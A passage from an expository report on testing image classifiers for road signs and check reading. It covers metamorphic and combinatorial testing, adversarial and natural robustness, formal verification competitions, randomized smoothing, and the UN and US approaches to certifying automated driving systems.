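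Testers also need handwriting from people who did not contribute to the training data. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the software reads handwriting it has already learned. For each condition, testers should report rejected checks separately from misread ones. Suppose shadows raise the reject rate from 17% to 50% while misreadings stay at 1% of all checks. The error rate among accepted checks then rises from 1.2% to 2%, and the clerks have about three times as much work.

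### Unfamiliar regions, rare signs and small images

A classifier can also fail on a clean sign if its training data included few like it. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 models for this in 2026. Their collection has 1,033,947 training images and 233,611 test images, including copies they rotated, recolored, blurred or otherwise altered. They kept all versions of an image in the same set, so no model was trained on an altered copy of a test image.

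For the regional test, the researchers used ten existing sign collections. For each one, they trained a model after removing that collection from the training data. Nine of the collections each came from a single region, and for those they also removed every other image from the same region. The rare-sign test covers categories with fewer than 40 test images, which also have few training images. The small-image test uses pictures of signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

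The table shows three of the models and the share of images each labeled correctly. ResNet50 is an older image network, ConvNeXt is a newer one, and CLIP learned from images paired with text before the researchers trained it on signs.

| Test | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 92.6% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| Held-out collections, average | 89.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Rare signs | 83.8% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
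| Small images | 87.7% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

ResNet50 misclassified rare signs more than twice as often as signs in general. CLIP lost much less accuracy and had the best score on nine of the ten held-out collections. It scored 97.2% on Polish signs, compared with 84.6% for ResNet50.

The regional test may be easier than it sounds. The held-out regions are mostly single countries, so a model tested on Polish signs could still have learned from similar German ones. CLIP's earlier training on captioned images may also have included signs from the held-out countries.

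Small images matter because a sign looks small while the car still has time to brake. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimeters wide appears 30 pixels wide at 25 meters, which is about the distance a car needs for a gentle stop from 30 mph.

The benchmark leaves out much of what a car has to do. Its images are already cropped to the sign, so the models did not have to find it, and they could not combine several frames. The collection includes signs in rain and fog and at night, but the small-image test measures how well the models handle lack of detail, not weather.

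Zhao and colleagues also drove a test vehicle along 1.4 kilometers of university roads with curves, roundabouts and intersections. A CLIP model labeled the signs in the camera images, a second model wrote out the traffic rule for each, and lidar helped place them on a three-dimensional map. The system placed 34 signs. The drive showed that the parts can work together, but 34 signs are too few to estimate the system's error rate precisely. Even if it had labeled all 34 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

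### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should leave the answer alone and then compares the two answers. For a classifier M, an image x and a change T, the test passes if

M(T(x)) = M(x)

The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, so this test can run on millions of unlabeled camera frames. However, it misses consistent errors, so a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign both before and after the change still passes.

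The change must not alter the image's correct label. A mirror image of a "turn left" sign means "turn right", and a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. When Zhao and colleagues rotated and flipped images to enlarge their collection, they restricted these changes for each kind of sign to preserve directions, words and numbers.

Arif and colleagues use a version with labels, in which the robustness score is the share of images that the model still reads correctly after a given change. They focus mainly on combinations of changes, because darkness and blur can occur together. If two changes act independently, the tester can multiply their scores. A model that scores 95% under blur and 80% in dim light should then score 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% under both. The real score may be much lower, because blur does more damage when contrast is already low.

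Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Three changes with six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations. With 10,000 images, a full test requires 2.16 million runs of the model. TestifAI, the method that Arif and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the changes and the levels of severity.
2. The program tests the unaltered images and every combination of one or two changes. In this example there are 1 + 15 + 75 = 91 such tests.
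3. It uses the results to train a random forest, a prediction model made of many decision trees.
4. The random forest predicts the scores for the other 125 combinations, in which all three changes are present.

The program can also stop a test early once the score has settled. Together, these shortcuts cut the number of model runs by 60% to 80%.

Arif and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, including German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The sign classifier correctly classified 97.6% of 12,630 unaltered test images. They then darkened the images to imitate night and shadow, overexposed them, blurred them and added video transmission errors. Accuracy fell further, and varied more from test to test, as they combined more of these changes. A sign classifier that passes separate tests for darkness and blur may therefore fail on a sign that is both dark and blurred.

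Across the five tasks, the method's estimates for groups of combinations were generally off by less than 7%. But the largest error was about 11 percentage points when all three changes were at severity 3 or higher. Safety testers care most about these severe combinations, so they should test them directly and use predictions for the milder ones. The estimates were also less accurate for handwritten digits than for driving scenes, even though the digit tests used ten times as many images.

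People still have to check the altered images, because some combinations of alterations leave a picture that nobody could identify, and failing on such a picture shouldn't count against a classifier. Arif and colleagues tried an automatic measure of image quality and found that images with the same score could be readable or unreadable.

### Does coverage predict faults?

Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, it is often the share of lines of code that ran. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. Tools such as DeepXplore generate new images to raise this share.

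The evidence that neuron coverage finds faults is poor. Arif and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal more errors, and that pursuing it often produces unnatural images. One likely reason it can miss errors is that a neuron can be active whether the final label is right or wrong. A 95% neuron coverage requirement would be easy to check, but meeting it would be little evidence that a car can read signs in the rain.

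Combinatorial coverage counts the combinations of conditions tested instead of the neurons activated. With three image changes at six levels each, 36 well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from different changes, while testing every combination would take 216. The method assumes that most failures involve only one or two conditions. If a classifier fails only when a sign is dark, blurred and partly hidden, the 36 tests may miss the failure. Unlike with neuron coverage, a regulator can still see which conditions the testers tried.

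### What natural tests miss

Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe earlier work on an artificial dataset, in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Random testing would miss such errors. The result concerns one mathematical dataset, and nobody had shown that it holds as strictly for photographs, but it shows that a very low natural error rate does not guarantee safety from attack.

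Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his coauthors on this point in a separate passage. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easy they are to find, whether they recur, and whether different models share them. A simple attack that takes one step along the gradient makes only one of the vast number of possible changes to each image, yet it fools most undefended models.

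Goodfellow proposes estimating how often attackers will be present and weighting accuracy with and without attackers accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, a robust model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This is close to the 7% threshold from the 2026 CIFAR-10 figures and far above the share of attacks in ordinary driving or check processing, which favors testing ordinary conditions first. It doesn't justify testing only ordinary conditions, because an attacker can repeat an attack that works.

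The available evidence suggests that one set of tests can't replace the other, because robustness to attacks doesn't necessarily bring robustness to ordinary changes, or the reverse. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. It still held up against attacks of that kind, but when Gilmer's group changed only background pixels, well away from the pen strokes, its accuracy fell to zero, even though every digit remained legible. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using any information about the model's internals, and the classifier made a mistake after a median of six tries.

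A stray pen stroke on a check could look much like one of those lines, so this matters for banks. But the experiment used one model and simple digit images, so it provides no direct evidence about rain or glare on road signs. Robey also treats small pixel changes and natural variation as separate problems and develops different training methods for them.

Training a model on random changes can make it very good at handling those same changes. For example, networks trained on distorted text puzzles learned to read them better than people do. But random changes disturb a model less than deliberate ones, and Gilmer and colleagues note that training on them also has less effect than training on attacks. A sign classifier that handles every level of simulated rain may still fail when someone places stickers on a sign to fool it.

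Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test that falls between the two approaches. Developers would train classifiers on some kinds of image changes, and testers would use kinds the developers had not seen. A check reader trained on varied ink and lighting might be tested on stray lines and unfamiliar backgrounds, and a sign classifier trained on rain and blur might be tested on dirt and graffiti. Such a test is easier to run reliably than a search for the worst possible input, and developers who had prepared only for the published test conditions would be at a disadvantage.

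## The case for mathematical proof of robustness

Attack tests and graded tests both use a limited number of images, so a classifier can pass them and still fail on an untested image. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of hardware and software, want to replace these tests with proofs wherever possible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs. They call guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems and note that neural networks largely lack them.

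One part of the contest shows that a search can miss failures. Its designers wrote 60 artificial test questions and, in some, hid failures where PGD, the standard gradient attack, rarely finds them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches with PGD, found none, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Because the designers set out to defeat PGD, the result doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary networks.

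### Local robustness

Verifiers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no change within a stated distance of a given image alters the label. In the form that Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, use for road signs, a network F is ε-locally robust at an image x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x

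A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 such values, so even with ε = 3 the number of permitted images has more than 10,000 digits. A proof covers all of these images, far more than any test could try.

Like a metamorphic test, the definition of robustness requires only that the label stay the same, even if it is wrong. Testers therefore count a proof only if the network also classifies the original image correctly.

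Local robustness also concerns one image at a time. It makes no sense to demand it at every possible image, because a series of changes, each smaller than ε, could turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed limit sign. If none of those changes could alter the label, both pictures would have the same label.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A verifier calculates how much the network's scores can change when the pixels change within their limits. If the correct label keeps the highest score for every allowed change, the network is robust at that image.

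Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each move by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons that replace negative values with zero, as most modern networks do:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The score for "stop" exceeds the score for "speed limit" by 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. The verifier has to show that this difference stays above zero.

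1. **Intervals.** Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each neuron lies between 0 and 0.2. The lead is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also too pessimistic, because the two neurons can never both be positive.
2. **Linear bounds.** The verifier can instead bound each neuron by a straight line. Writing t for x₁ − x₂, it finds that h₁ is at most 0.1 + t/2 and h₂ is at most 0.1 − t/2. When it adds the two lines, t cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 and the lead is at least 0.1. The label cannot change.
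3. **Splitting.** In larger networks, the lines are often still too loose. The verifier then picks a neuron and treats "positive" and "zero" as separate cases. In the toy network, if x₁ is larger, h₂ is zero and the lead is at least 0.1, and the same holds the other way round.

In the third step, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps splitting cases until it has proved them all, found an image that changes the label (a counterexample), or run out of time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

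### Why exact proof becomes expensive

Each split can double the number of cases. Thirty neurons that might each be either positive or zero give about a billion combinations, and image networks can have thousands of such neurons. A good verifier settles most cases many at a time, but Postovan and Erașcu note that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

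The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of undecided neurons, which could be on or off depending on how the image changes. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those statements let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons decided.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces the verifier's worst-case bound on the error along with the ordinary error. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organizers, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, and those alone took about 35 days of computing time.

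A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and provably still would after any pixel changes within a set limit. This is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, while an attack test gives an upper bound. For one of the six networks, at a limit of 2/255 per pixel, the verifier certified 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on another 14.3%, so true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%.

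Requiring proof currently means accepting much lower accuracy. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of Kaulen's networks had a certified accuracy of 35.5% and classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.3% under attack at the same limit and 93.6% on unaltered images. A carmaker that insisted on proof would therefore have to use a classifier that makes several times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

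### Results on road signs and digits

Postovan and Erașcu built a road-sign benchmark for the contest. They trained three networks on 43 kinds of German road signs, choosing designs for accuracy and small size. The networks are binarized, meaning their weights are mostly +1 or −1, which suits the limited computers in cars. The most accurate network takes up 226 kilobytes, compared with 6.9 megabytes in ordinary form, and classified 96.5% of German test images correctly. The other two reached 95.3% and 81.5%.

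For three randomly chosen test images per network, programs had to determine whether the label would stay the same under changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels in every pixel value. They had eight minutes for each of the 45 questions. No program from the 2022 contest could handle them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and no program proved robustness for any of the 45.

Only 18 questions allowed changes of 10 or 15 levels, so at least 18 of the counterexamples changed no pixel value by more than 5 levels, or 2% of the range. The result tables of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) list more than a dozen sign questions that α,β-CROWN answered by finding a counterexample in about 8.5 seconds each.

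The sign networks are also unusually hard to verify. A binarized neuron outputs either −1 or +1, so if its input might fall on either side of zero, the verifier must allow for both values, however small the change in the image. α,β-CROWN had much better results on other benchmarks from 2026, as the table of its answers shows.

| Network | What may change | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
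|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, binarized | Every pixel, by up to 1 to 15 levels | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small object detector | Every pixel, within a limit | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | The slant of the writing | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Indoor objects | The camera's position or angle | 100 | 93 | 6 |

The detector is a reduced version of YOLO v2 for 52-by-52-pixel images. Its designers used adversarial training, which probably explains much of the difference from the sign networks. A proof for this detector means at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. For a car, that would rule out a missed sign, which matters as much as ruling out a wrong label.

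Proving robustness to ordinary pixel changes remains difficult even for simple images. Another benchmark used small networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, some of them with certified training. Of its 180 questions, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 25 and found counterexamples in 127. None of these proportions measures how robust networks are in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks and limits and often leave out easy cases.

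### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner made one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the long term, the organizers want each program to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

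Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every step. If two scores are almost tied, a proof about the network on paper may therefore not hold for the chip in the car. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same altered image could fool a network on one machine and not on another. Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

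### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of individual neurons, so it works for networks of any size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and outputs the most common label. The guarantee applies only to this voting procedure, so a car or check reader would have to use it instead of running the original classifier once.

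The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.99) = 2.33. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

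The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/s standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers z(pA) by r/s and raises z(pB) by r/s. The two labels tie when z(pA) − r/s = z(pB) + r/s, and solving for r gives R.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

If black is 0 and white is 1, flipping one pixel moves the image by 1, and flipping n pixels moves it by √n. A radius of 1.16 covers one flipped pixel but not two, which move the image by 1.41. It also covers changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by about 4% of the range from black to white. The seven flips that caused most digits to be misclassified in the experiment by Balkanski and colleagues move the image by 2.65. Covering them with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.14, more than the difference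 between black and white.

The program must also estimate pA from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. With s = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.6, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 1.9. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance of error that the tester chooses. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more detail, which is a particular problem for distant signs only 30 pixels wide.

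### Two theorems about black-and-white images

A check reader's input is black and white, and here Balkanski and colleagues proved that very robust classifiers exist. Their first theorem concerns images with d pixels and m classes. It states that some classifier has, in every class, at least one image whose label survives

d/4 − √(2d ln m)/2

pixel flips. For digit images, with d = 784 and m = 10, this is about 165 flips, or a fifth of the image.

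The proof uses one random black-and-white pattern for each class. Random patterns differ in almost half their pixels, and the ten can be chosen so that any two differ in at least 331 pixels. The classifier assigns each image to the class whose pattern it matches best. To change a pattern's label, an attacker has to flip about half the pixels in which it differs from another pattern.

The second theorem covers typical images instead of the best one in each class. There is a two-class classifier for which a random image with d pixels needs, on average, at least √d/8 flips to change its label. That is 3.5 flips for a digit image and 125 for an image with a million pixels.

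Neither theorem's classifier can read handwriting. The first theorem's guarantee covers images that look like random static. The second theorem's classifier only checks whether more than half the pixels are white, so it would give almost every handwritten digit the same label, since most of the image is background. Balkanski and colleagues used the theorems to show that no attack is guaranteed to succeed against every classifier by flipping only a few pixels, but a bank can't conclude anything from them about its own software.

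### What pixel distance leaves out

The strongest objection to these proofs is that they cover the wrong changes. A shadow that halves the brightness of a white area lowers a pixel value of 220 by 110 levels, more than seven times the largest change in the road-sign benchmark, yet a person hardly notices it. A sticker changes only part of the sign but may turn white pixels black, and a stray pen stroke on a check can flip dozens of pixels.

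Larger limits would not always help, because changing a few pixels can change what an image means. On a check scanned at 200 dots per inch, a decimal point half a millimeter wide covers about a dozen pixels. A check reader proven to ignore any dozen pixel flips in an image of "10.00" would have to give the same reading with the decimal point missing. The problem is less severe for isolated digits, but a short stroke can still turn a 1 into a 7.

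A proof about the network also doesn't cover the image processing before it. If the software converts gray values below 128 to black, a background at 128 turns black when the light dims by a single level. Hundreds of pixels might flip at once, far beyond any limit the proof allowed for. The verifier would have to include the conversion in its analysis to cover this.

### Proofs about shadows, slants and stickers

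Supporters reply that a verifier can use a better description of the change. A uniform shadow multiplies every pixel value by the same factor c, so the verifier has only one unknown. It can divide the range of c from 0.5 to 1 into 50 pieces of 0.01 each. Within a piece, a pixel at 220 varies by only 2.2 levels, and 50 small proofs cover the whole range of shadows. Rotation works similarly, with the angle as the unknown. However, the number of proofs rises quickly with more unknowns. A shadow whose edge crosses the sign also needs a position and an angle, and dividing each of the three unknowns into 50 pieces requires 125,000 proofs.

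The benchmark on slanted digits uses another method, which Robey also covers in his thesis. A second neural network learns to produce slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier analyzes the two networks as one. Six programs in the 2026 contest solved all 72 problems. The proofs cover every image that the second network can produce within the stated range, but not real handwriting that slants in a way the network never learned.

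Such proofs are still far from covering the camera movement of a driving car. The benchmark on indoor objects allows movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter. A car at 30 mph travels that far in less than a microsecond, and it travels 67 centimeters between frames at 20 frames per second.

Voting can make it possible to prove that a sticker won't change a classifier's answer. Suppose a program cuts a sign image 64 pixels wide into 64 overlapping vertical bands, each four pixels wide and starting one pixel after the previous one, with the last few wrapping around to the other edge. It classifies each band separately and outputs the label with the most votes. A sticker 10 pixels wide touches at most 13 bands. At worst, all 13 votes switch from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by 26, so any larger lead is safe. If "stop" wins by 50 votes to 10, no sticker of that width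 can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

This guarantee describes a realistic attack much better than a limit on how much each pixel can change. But a band four pixels wide shows very little of a sign, so the classifier will often misclassify the sign, and leads of 40 votes may be rare. Attackers in the stop-sign experiments also used several stickers at once. Two stickers of the same width could touch 26 bands, which would require a lead of more than 52 votes.

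### The next image

Robustness certificates cover only the images that the testers verified. If a classifier is provably robust on 99% of 10,000 test images, the percentage for new images is still a statistical estimate, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test images resemble those the car encounters on the road.

One answer is to certify each new image as it arrives, but a car has no time for an exact proof. On small photographs in the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN typically took about half a minute per proof. A car at 30 mph travels about 400 meters in that time. Voting on bands is much faster, but the car still needs a safe response when the certificate fails.

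Banks are in a better position, because a check can wait for a clerk to read it. Check-reading software could accept only amounts whose labels provably stay the same when a few pixels are flipped, and reject the rest. This would raise the reject rate, and the bank would have to choose the number of flips carefully so that the guarantee covers specks and uneven ink but not a missing decimal point.

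## What regulators and standards require: safety cases or fixed tests

A regulator has to decide about a whole car or payment process, but a proof covers one network and one set of images. Vehicle regulators disagree about how a manufacturer should show that a car is safe. For automated driving, the United Nations has chosen safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United States plans fixed tests with a pass mark, like those for brakes.

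### What each side argues

Supporters of safety cases point first to the differences in design between automated driving systems (ADSs), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while switched on. A hidden stop sign is easy for a system whose map already contains it and hard for one that relies mostly on its cameras, so the result of any single test depends on which weakness it probes. A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can also tune its cars to pass them.

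Some newer systems have no separate sign classifier, so a pass mark for sign classification could not be applied to them. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan proposed that UN experts examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan's paper also lists the drawbacks of these systems for anyone writing a safety case, since outsiders can hardly see how the model reaches a decision or find the cause of an accident.

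Supporters of fixed tests point out that the company seeking approval writes its own safety case. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, argued that rules about a company's processes depend on individual judgment and set no minimum level of safety. It added that a manufacturer told to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without being told how many are enough, faces an infinite test space. A fixed test gives the manufacturer, the regulator and the public the same answer. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, wants standards that let a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*,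 2026).

The trade group supports the UN rules and calls safety cases valuable, but it opposes government review of them before cars go on sale. It also cites NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary scheme, in which the agency admitted that the data and metrics needed for performance standards did not yet exist. Until they do, the group would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than the standards the group criticizes.

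### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving. It voted on them twice, under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, the rules are UN Regulation No. 185, and a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The rules adopted under that agreement are Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

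Neither text is binding on manufacturers yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But in a formal notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted, and take effect, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take at least 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

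Under the 1998 agreement, each country that accepts the regulation begins its own process to bring it into national law. A country that decides not to do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*).

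The rules place four main duties on a manufacturer:

- **Safety management system.** The company needs an organized way of finding and controlling risks, from development until the cars leave the road, and auditors from inside and outside the company check it. For sign recognition, this might include deciding who can release a new version of the classifier and how reports of misread signs reach its engineers.
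- **Safety case.** The company has to argue, with evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, the roads, weather, lighting and speeds for which it is designed.
- **Credible test environments.** Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the company has to show that its simulations are realistic enough for the conclusions it draws from them.
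- **Monitoring in service.** After release, the company watches how its cars perform, investigates incidents, reports serious ones to the authorities and uses the findings to update its list of hazards.

The duty to justify simulations matters especially for image recognition. Some driving simulators give the planning software a list of objects, such as "stop sign, 40 meters ahead", and never run the classifier, so their results are no evidence about whether it misreads signs. Other simulators generate camera images, but a simulated sticker may lack the glare or printing errors that determine whether a real one fools the classifier. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a change made in June to address such gaps. The change requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

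In March, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, a representative of Japan, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Authorities can still run their own tests. Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, including scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the system's design conditions. An assessor could therefore test the system on a stop sign that is half hidden or has stickers on it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that such tests are not precisely defined, so a manufacturer cannot know what to expect.

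The rules don't cover driver assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. A separate UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, governs these systems and leaves the driver responsible for the car. Many of the cars that read signs today use driver assistance of this kind.

### A safety case for a stop sign

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi company claims its cars overlook about one stop sign in 100,000. It argues that a car overlooks a sign only if the map lacks the sign and the cameras also miss it. As evidence, it offers an audit in which one sign in 1,000 was missing from the map, and road tests in which the cameras missed one sign in 100. Multiplying the two gives

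1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. But a sign that is missing from the map is often new or temporary. It may stand at roadworks, on an unusual post, half hidden by equipment. If the cameras miss one in ten of those signs, the true rate is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is ten times worse than the company claimed.

Separate fixed tests of the map and the cameras would each give accurate results, but neither would show that their failures are related. A reviewer who asks whether the failures are independent would find the problem, and the main advantage of a safety case is that a reviewer can ask such questions. However, a reviewer who accepts multiplying the two failure rates would approve a car that misses ten times as many signs as the documents suggest. As the carmakers complain, the quality of the approval depends on the reviewer.

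### Signs and manipulated inputs in the UN rules

The UN text covers sign reading under general clauses. The ADS must detect and respond to objects and events that matter for driving, obey the traffic rules where it operates, avoid causing collisions, and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, so a manufacturer doesn't have to reach any particular accuracy on stop signs.

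The draft guidance doesn't set the amount of testing either. It lists four ways to judge test coverage: by operating environment, driving competencies, scenario types and rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these is enough alone. For tests of how the car falls back to a safe state, a proposed revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The revised wording encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and their number.

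The comparison with a human driver is arguably the clause most relevant to manipulated signs. A careful driver still recognizes a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past one falls short of the standard. A careful driver may miss a sign that someone has stolen, so the standard is less strict there. The clause therefore covers roughly the inputs that researchers call adversarial examples. It doesn't specify how hard a manufacturer should look for them, and the standard is difficult to apply because there is no agreed measure of a competent and careful driver.

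The guidance on cybersecurity is less helpful. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would report any cybersecurity threat to an electronic control unit (an onboard computer) that matters for safety. A sticker on a road sign leaves every control unit working as designed, so a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report the sticker as a cybersecurity threat.

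Monitoring may also miss misread signs that cause no accident. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that could warn of danger before a crash. One was the distance to the vehicle ahead, tested on a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a random crash would be rated more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But this measure can't detect a car running a stop sign at an empty intersection, because there is no vehicle ahead. To detect that error, the manufacturer would have to compare the car's behavior with a map or have someone review the video.

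The rules are still changing. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and the Netherlands has proposed adding an AI management system to cover training data, model development and testing. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

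### Standards that fill in the safety case

Several technical standards describe in more detail what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, is written for autonomous products. It mostly lists topics that a safety case must address, including perception, machine learning, maintenance and the behavior of other road users, and it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show, after release, whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. In the stop-sign example, the company would have to keep checking how many signs are missing from its map. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

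ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera that cannot read a sign against low sun is working as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing. Graded tests of rain, glare and faded paint fit into this work. The standard clearly covers a faded sign, but it arguably doesn't cover a sign that an attacker has altered, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats.

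ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification (PAS) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts vehicle safety engineering to AI. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, then specifies what the training and test data must contain. For a sign classifier, the data might have to include every sign used in the countries where the car is sold, seen from distances that leave the car time to brake. The developer then uses test results and other evidence to argue that the component meets its requirements. Like the other two standards, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal accuracy threshold.

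UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, comes closer to requiring attack tests, and it already applies to ordinary cars as well as automated ones. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to do an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type, reduce the risks, and test whether its protective measures work before applying for approval. The approval authority then tests a sample of those measures, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was insufficient. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for at most three years, and must keep looking for attacks on cars already on the road.

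It is debatable whether this regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign. It defines cybersecurity as protecting road vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Sign recognition is a vehicle function, and someone who places stickers to fool it is attacking that function. But the attacker never touches an electronic component or sends the car a message. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages, such as fake satellite positioning signals. These have an effect similar to that of a doctored sign, but they reach the car electronically.

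A manufacturer could therefore leave stickers out of both analyses. Its safety engineers might treat them as an attack, which ISO 21448 excludes, while its security engineers might treat them as a problem with perception. A single safety case for the whole car should prevent this, provided the reviewer asks which team is responsible for stickers.

### The American plan for repeatable tests

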